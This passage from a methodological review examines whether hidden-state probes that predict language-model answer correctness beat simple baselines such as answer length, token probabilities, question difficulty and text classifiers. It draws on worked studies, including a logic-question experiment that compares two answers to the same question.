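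In a separate experiment, disabling four attention heads at layer 16 removed or reversed the drop in confidence on most of 20 strongly sensitive families. This helps show where the sensitivity arises, but it does not test whether the probe is better than entropy.

### Three ways to deal with a known cue

A researcher who knows that a cue such as length or topic predicts the label has three main ways to keep that cue from inflating the probe's score.

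The first method is to filter the data until the cue no longer predicts the label, as Ahdritz and colleagues did with their entropy bands. Filtering is simple and works for any kind of probe, but the result applies only to the cases that remain. A detector in use has to handle every case.

Matching also works for cues other than answer length. In the history-and-chemistry example, matching by topic would leave only 3,000 of the 9,600 right-wrong pairs, so the estimate would be noisier. Researchers can also construct matched cases. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* did this for part of its study, using a language model to make correct claims from doctors' replies to patients on Reddit false with minimal edits. The true and false claims averaged 17.8 and 17.7 words, and word count scored 0.51. Probes scored 0.695 and 0.680 on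 the two larger models and 0.606 and 0.542 on the two smaller ones. Length can't explain the higher scores, but edited claims may differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own.

Putting the cue in the baseline keeps every case and directly measures what hidden states add. This is usually the best option, but it works only if the researcher measures the cue well. Suppose correctness depends on how famous the person in the question is, and the baseline uses Wikipedia page views to measure fame. Hidden states may reflect fame more accurately than page views do, so the probe could beat the baseline even if hidden states contain no other useful information.

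A related method removes the cue from the hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* fits a linear regression from prompt length to each of the 2,560 hidden-state values and gives the probe the residuals. This removes only the linear effect of length, so the residuals may still encode, for example, that a prompt is unusually short or long.

### Testing baselines on changed data

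A probe's score often falls when the questions change, but the baselines may fall just as far, so researchers should run every baseline on the new data too. The medical study did this for changes in writing style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 500 exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, in four styles. The researchers trained probes on the textbook-style versions of 400 questions. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models.

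| Style | Probe, as compared with the baselines | Probe, new questions only | P(True) | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.775 | 0.761 | 0.671 |
| Patient | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| Clinical note | 0.704 | 0.631 | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Casual | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.676 | 0.631 |

The first column of scores comes from the study's comparison with output baselines. For the three rewritten styles, its averages match those in an appendix for a test that included reworded versions of the probe's training questions. P(True) needs no training, so it had no such advantage. With the probe's scores on new questions instead, P(True) is about 0.04 ahead on each of the two larger models, where the original comparison showed a near tie. P(True) is also well ahead on clinical notes.

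Even the scores on new questions are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer for each style. With a single layer chosen on textbook questions, the probe's average drop on the other styles was 0.160 instead of 0.095.

When the researchers tested the probe on two other exam collections, its AUROC fell by 0.21 on MedMCQA and by 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU. They conclude that the signal depends partly on how a dataset is built, but answer length may be a simpler explanation for much of the drop. Claude tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, so word count alone scored between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten answers. On the original MedQA options, word count scored 0.52, and a probe trained and tested on those options scored 0.653.

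The score of 0.653 is a fairer reference point for the other collections, whose answer options were apparently not rewritten. The textbook probe scored about 0.65 on MMLU and 0.56 on MedMCQA, so the drop from 0.653 is almost zero on MMLU and about 0.09 on MedMCQA. The comparison is rough because it involves two differently trained probes, but it suggests that the rewriting inflated the starting score.

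The study compares the output baselines only across writing styles. P(True) scores on MedMCQA would help show whether the probe transfers badly or the models themselves can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones there.

### Plain linear probes as baselines for complex ones

A probe that combines many layers or uses its own neural network should be compared with a well-tuned linear probe, because any advantage has to justify the extra complexity. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares a linear (logistic) probe with twelve alternatives on three models and three datasets. The linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.952. Eleven alternatives scored between 0.680 and 0.890, and the twelfth, which transfers a probe between datasets, had no comparable score.

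Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, was an important part of the linear probe's success. Training minimises

½ Σ wⱼ² + C × (total log loss on the training data)

so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. With thousands of weights, a weak penalty lets the probe fit noise. On instruction-tuned models, lowering C from 1 to 0.001 raised the best-layer probe from 0.935 to 0.957 and a last-layer probe from 0.889 to 0.921. A new design could easily appear to win by 0.02 or 0.03 if its linear competitor used the default setting.

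The comparison doesn't show that published complex methods are useless, because Lee and colleagues designed the alternatives to test particular ideas, and some of them discard most of the hidden state. One uses only 12 numbers that summarise how the length of the hidden-state vector changes across layers. Lee and colleagues ran a stronger test using the official code for CLAP, a published probe that applies attention across layers. CLAP scored 0.928, compared with 0.954 for a simple average of linear probes from five layers.

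All three datasets also consist of ready-made answers, so the scores may partly reflect wording. Length alone scored at most 0.61, but the paper reports no classifier trained on the answers' wording. It describes ordinary stratified folds, so answers to the same question may have been in both the training and the test data. Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot on answers the model had generated itself, where the direction between the average hidden states for true and false answers scored 0.477. A different type of probe could therefore work best on generated answers.

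Other results mostly support starting with a linear probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that DRIFT, whose classifier has 49,164 inputs, scored within 0.004 of a simpler single-layer probe on HaluBench. In the medical study, a small neural network improved the average AUROC by 0.037, but its interval overlapped with the linear probe's in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, Li and colleagues measured a gain over baseline of 0.029 with a linear probe and only 0.005 with a neural network. A more flexible probe can therefore make hidden states look less useful than they are.

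Extra complexity does sometimes help, as it did for the LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues, though these also changed the language model.

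## Separating foresight from question difficulty: a worked case

When a probe predicts early in a model's reasoning that the answer will be wrong, it may have detected that this attempt is going badly, or only that the question is hard. In the November 2026 version of the study, Kirin tried to separate the two by adding a series of baselines. Most of them weakened the original claim, and the strongest remaining evidence comes from comparing two answers to the same question.

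### Cutting at the final answer

The study's main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters. It is a *looped* model, meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times on each token before predicting the next one. The probe uses hidden states from three layers on all four loops, averaged over the tokens, which gives 24,576 numbers per answer.

Most of the tests use synthetic logic questions. Each question gives some facts and if-then rules, and the model has to classify a statement as true, false or unknown. A truth-table program computes the correct answer. The model answered every question four times and was prompted to end each response with a line giving its final answer.

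In the first test, Kirin cut each answer just before that line. On 680 questions, a baseline of answer length and token probabilities scored 0.652 and the hidden states scored 0.763. In one set, 56% of the parseable answers had already stated the correct conclusion above the cut, so the score is not evidence of foresight, although earlier versions of the study called this prediction "strictly pre-answer". In some other answers the cut came too early, because the model wrote an empty answer line before it started to reason.

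The same test on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) had a different flaw. Kirin also cut the text off where the correct number first appeared, to keep that number out of it. The correctness label depends on the same number, so the position of the cut could reveal the label.

### Stopping after 48 tokens

Kirin then generated about 600 new logic questions and gave the probe only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer. A detector removed answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. Kirin chose 48 tokens without using correctness labels, as the longest cut tested at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion. Because the cut is fixed, answer length cannot help the probe.

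On 412 held-out answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758. The mean and minimum log-probability of the 48 tokens gave 0.515, so the gain was 0.243. The detector for stated answers had missed one way of stating an answer, but removing the 15 answers that used it left the gain almost unchanged, at 0.253. This test deals with the objection that the probe was checking a stated conclusion.

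Comparing the probe with the log-probabilities doesn't rule out question difficulty as the explanation. The log-probabilities barely beat chance, so a probe that only recognised question difficulty would have beaten them too. After seeing the result, Kirin found that prompt length and proof depth (the number of rules the solution has to apply) scored 0.686 on the same answers.

### A fault in the combined predictor

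Kirin had been measuring what hidden states add to a baseline by putting the hidden states and the baseline features into one list and compressing it with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces a long list of numbers with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between examples as possible. PCA does not use the labels, so it can discard a feature that predicts correctness very well if that feature accounts for little of the variation.

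Here, rescaling gave every number in the list the same variance, so the four baseline features, alongside 24,576 hidden-state values, contributed only 4/24,580 of the total variance, or 0.016%. In the first 170 questions, they received 0.011% of the weight. The combined predictor had become a probe on hidden states alone, which explains why it and the hidden-state probe both scored exactly 0.758 in the 48-token test. A tie like that is a good reason to check whether the baseline features have almost no weight.

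The reported gain was therefore only the probe's score minus the baseline's, which understates the gain whenever the baseline contains useful information that the hidden states lack. On a second set of questions, described next, a baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683, so the faulty method would have given a gain of about 0.002. Kirin's corrected method, which compresses only the hidden states and then adds the baseline features, gave a combined score of 0.734, a gain of 0.053. The fault probably had little effect on the earlier gain of 0.243, because a baseline that scores 0.515 contains almost no useful information.

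### Putting difficulty in the baseline

The second set has 1,164 new questions, and Kirin committed to its analysis before generating any answers. The baseline now includes six features of each question: its correct option, proof depth, prompt length, and the number of facts, rules and variables.

The baseline uses the correct option, even though nobody would know it for a new question, because the hidden states appear to contain it. On the first set, Kirin trained a probe to predict which option the model would give. When the model answered wrong, this probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's own option only 17% of the time. For example, if the model does worse when the correct option is "unknown", a probe could use that to predict errors without detecting anything about the attempt. Including the correct option in the baseline removes this advantage.

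The table gives AUROCs after 48 tokens. The first two rows use the faulty combined predictor.

| Set | Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second | Log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second | Log-probabilities and six question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
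| Second | The same and the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

With the question features included, the interval for the gain contains zero, so the result counts as unresolved under Kirin's plan. The plan also didn't specify how to break ties when dividing questions into cross-validation folds. The software breaks them in an arbitrary order, and the result depends on that order. Over 31 random orders, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

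The fall from 0.153 to 0.053 does not show that about two-thirds of the signal was question difficulty. If the hidden states and the baseline carried the same information, their combined score would be about 0.68. If their signals were independent, the earlier formula for combining two signals would give about 0.75. The actual score of 0.734 is closer to 0.75, but the interval includes both values. Kirin rightly makes no claim about how much of the probe's information is difficulty.

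### Two answers to the same question

Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty without measuring it. The model answered each question four times with random sampling, so some questions received both correct and incorrect answers. These answers share a prompt, proof depth and correct option, so a baseline that uses only the question can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

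On the second set, 43 held-out questions gave 73 such pairs. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%), while the log-probabilities and question features together did so in 52%. This planned comparison is the study's best evidence that the probe detects something about the attempt as well as the question.

That information was also visible in the text. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. Kirin then used all 237 pairs, scoring each answer with a predictor that had not trained on its question. TF-IDF ranked 76% correctly and the probe 71%. The within-question result therefore supports foresight of some kind, but not the claim that the probe adds information beyond the text.

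A further check suggests that both predictors were picking up an early sign that the model would answer quickly, and quick answers to these questions were more often wrong. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the conclusion came earlier in the incorrect answer than in the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. Nearly all these conclusions came after the 48 tokens the probe read, so it was rarely seeing the conclusions themselves.

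Kirin notes that this is consistent with the model moving quickly towards a wrong answer. The token limit may also contribute. About 36% of attempts reached the 448-token limit, and only 70% gave a final answer that could be marked. If slow attempts heading for a wrong answer often ran out of tokens, they would have dropped out of the comparison, and the remaining wrong answers would tend to be quick.

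### Stronger readers of the text

To get a stronger text baseline than TF-IDF, Kirin fine-tuned two other language models, DeBERTa-v3-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B, to predict correctness from the prompt and the first 48 tokens. On the first set, the probe scored 0.758, well above TF-IDF (0.641) and Qwen (0.552) but below DeBERTa (0.770).

That 0.770 is sensitive to how the answers were labelled. The original labels used the last answer the model stated, and Kirin later relabelled the set using the first. This changed only 77 of 1,745 labels, but DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777. Neither DeBERTa score is reliable, because each reader used a single random seed and the relabelled test had just 29 wrong answers.

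The second set gives firmer evidence. DeBERTa scored 0.701 across questions and the probe scored 0.683, while both scored 0.738 on all 237 within-question pairs. (The probe's score differs slightly from the 71% above because it was fitted differently.) Qwen trailed in both comparisons. Since a different model with access to the same text did as well as the probe, these results don't support the self-knowledge claim either.

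### Where the result did not repeat

The next table gives the probe's within-question scores for all the tests made before the model states an answer. Ouro-RLTT is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking after further training.

| Test | Pairs | Probe | 95% interval | Planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, second set, held-out questions | 73 | 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.83 | Yes |
| Logic, second set, all questions | 237 | 0.71 | 0.65 to 0.77 | No |
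| Logic, first set, all questions | 209 | 0.68 | 0.60 to 0.76 | No |
| GSM8K | 253 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | No |
| Logic, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 102 | 0.57 | 0.46 to 0.67 | Yes |

On GSM8K the model got about 95% of the problems right, which left few errors to learn from. The probe's gain across questions was 0.059, with an interval from −0.039 to 0.156. The interval for the within-question score rules out an effect as large as the 0.71 found on all the logic pairs, but a smaller effect is still possible.

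The test on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking used the same 1,164 logic questions and a cut at 32 tokens. It is hard to interpret because, in most of the outputs Kirin inspected, the model had not started reasoning by then and was instead adding invented options to the list in the prompt. Fewer than half of this checkpoint's outputs included a final answer.

The timing checks and the comparisons with fine-tuned readers also came after the main results, although Kirin fixed the readers' settings before training them. Their findings give good reasons to doubt a strong interpretation of the 74%, but they need to be confirmed on a new set of questions.

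The planned positive result comes from 43 questions from one synthetic task and one checkpoint of a small model. It shows that the first 48 tokens can contain information about how an attempt will end, beyond the question's difficulty, but it doesn't support a claim about larger models or language models in general. One person designed and analysed the experiments, and the weights of Ouro-RLTT are not public, so nobody else can fully repeat them. In the study's favour, Kirin fixed the main analyses in advance, reported the unresolved results and withdrew the earlier "pre-answer" claim.

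The case for using the probe as a detector is even narrower. Kirin built a baseline from the finished answers, using their length, their token probabilities and how many of the four samples agreed. Adding the early probe to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept, so the probe's advantage is that it is available sooner.

### Predicting success before the reasoning starts

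Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) made a similar claim in *Knowing Before Saying*, with fewer baselines. They trained a small neural network on the last prompt token's hidden state to predict whether step-by-step reasoning would solve a mathematics problem. For each model and dataset, they used 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, half of which the model solved. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of network on a text representation from BERT. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of predictions made before the model had written anything.

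| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: BERT | Llama 3.1 8B: probe | Mistral 7B: BERT | Mistral 7B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| Olympiad problems | 69.1 | 76.4 | 68.8 | 71.8 |
| Chinese school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 65.5 | 67.1 |

The probe beat BERT every time, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest leads could be due to chance. On the Olympiad problems with Llama, BERT alone beat guessing by 19.1 points, compared with 26.4 for the probe.

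Afzal and colleagues conclude that the hidden states encode information about intermediate calculations that BERT cannot capture. A simpler explanation is that an 8-billion-parameter model represents the difficulty of a mathematics problem better than BERT does. It is risky to infer what hidden states encode from one text baseline, because the result can depend on the baseline chosen. In Kirin's first set, the probe clearly beat two text classifiers but tied with a third. Comparing answers to the same problem could have helped, but the researchers generated only one answer per problem, at a temperature of zero.

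For Mistral on AQuA, the BERT text baseline also beat the probe at every checkpoint from 60% to 90% of the way through the solution. Afzal and colleagues found that Mistral's wrong solutions often suggested that the question was faulty, a pattern that a text classifier can easily learn.

### Other within-question tests

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why ordinary test sets can hide the problem. If λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question, then

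AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

With one answer per question, as in the study by Afzal and colleagues, λ is zero. Sampling more answers per question barely raises it. If every question has the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong answers as the others, λ is 1/Q, where Q is the number of questions, so with 500 questions it's 0.2%. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a score based on the gap between a model's top logits had an AUROC of 0.801 on pairs from different questions and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The overall AUROC was 0.799, which barely reflects the weaker same-question result.

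Bulut rebuilt an earlier probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of reasoning, using 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts each. The probe scored 0.849 overall, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, its within-question score was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527). Ranking each attempt only by how often the *other* attempts at the same problem succeeded scored 0.981 overall.

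A probe trained across problems may learn how hard each problem is and miss a weaker signal about the individual attempt. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. A separate analysis found that the signal was concentrated in three problems. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. This resembles the timing effect in Kirin's logic questions and suggests that failures from hurried answers may be among the easiest to predict.

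In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop for four models. They sampled 32 attempts per question and trained probes on hidden states 15% of the way through the reasoning. On average, AUROC fell from 0.68 across questions to 0.55 within questions on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on harder mathematics, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a logic task.

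Training directly on pairs from the same question gave much better within-question scores, from 0.61 to 0.94. But for these scores, He and colleagues used hidden states from just before the model gave its answer, when the reasoning may already have reached a conclusion. Kirin's first test had the same problem. Such a probe can help choose among finished attempts, but its scores are poor evidence of foresight.

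*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su et al., 2026) reports a more positive result. A probe on the first reasoning step scored 0.787, and a TF-IDF classifier on that step's text scored 0.590. The gap could be due to question difficulty, because the hidden state also reflects the question, which the text of the first step may not repeat. The paper's within-question check covered 13 to 24 problems per model and apparently used the whole solution. In four models, error scores were 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for wrong attempts than for right ones, which would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores were normally distributed. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match its table.) In a fifth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the difference was 0.30 in the opposite direction, though with only 14 problems that could easily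 be chance. These results suggest that some models' hidden states carry some information about the attempt by the end of the reasoning, but they don't show that it is there at the first step.

The early signal is also weak in AI agents, which work through a task over many turns. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) trained hidden-state probes on ten attempts at each of 500 programming tasks. Among attempts at the same task, the probes averaged 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for another over the first ten turns. For the second model, the test could rule out a score of about 0.554 or more. On one dataset, predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour improved from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

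Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also simulated how accurate a predictor must be for stopping bad runs early to solve more tasks with the same number of tokens. The predictor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The threshold will be different for short logic questions, but a score of 0.74 can reflect real foresight and still be too low to act on.

Within-question comparisons also have limitations. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, reports the within-problem score of the best layer but doesn't confirm the choice of layer on a separate test set, so its scores may be too high. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses a probe to rank candidate answers to a single factual question. Differences in question difficulty therefore can't explain the ranking, but the design tests whether the model knows the fact rather than whether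 an attempt will succeed.

Pooling attempts by different models creates another shortcut. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) compared coding agents on the same software issue and found that the model's identity alone gave a within-issue AUROC of 0.72. Two predictors that used the agents' actions scored 0.60 and 0.61, and neither helped identify failed runs once the model was known. A fair comparison therefore has to hold both the model and the question fixed.
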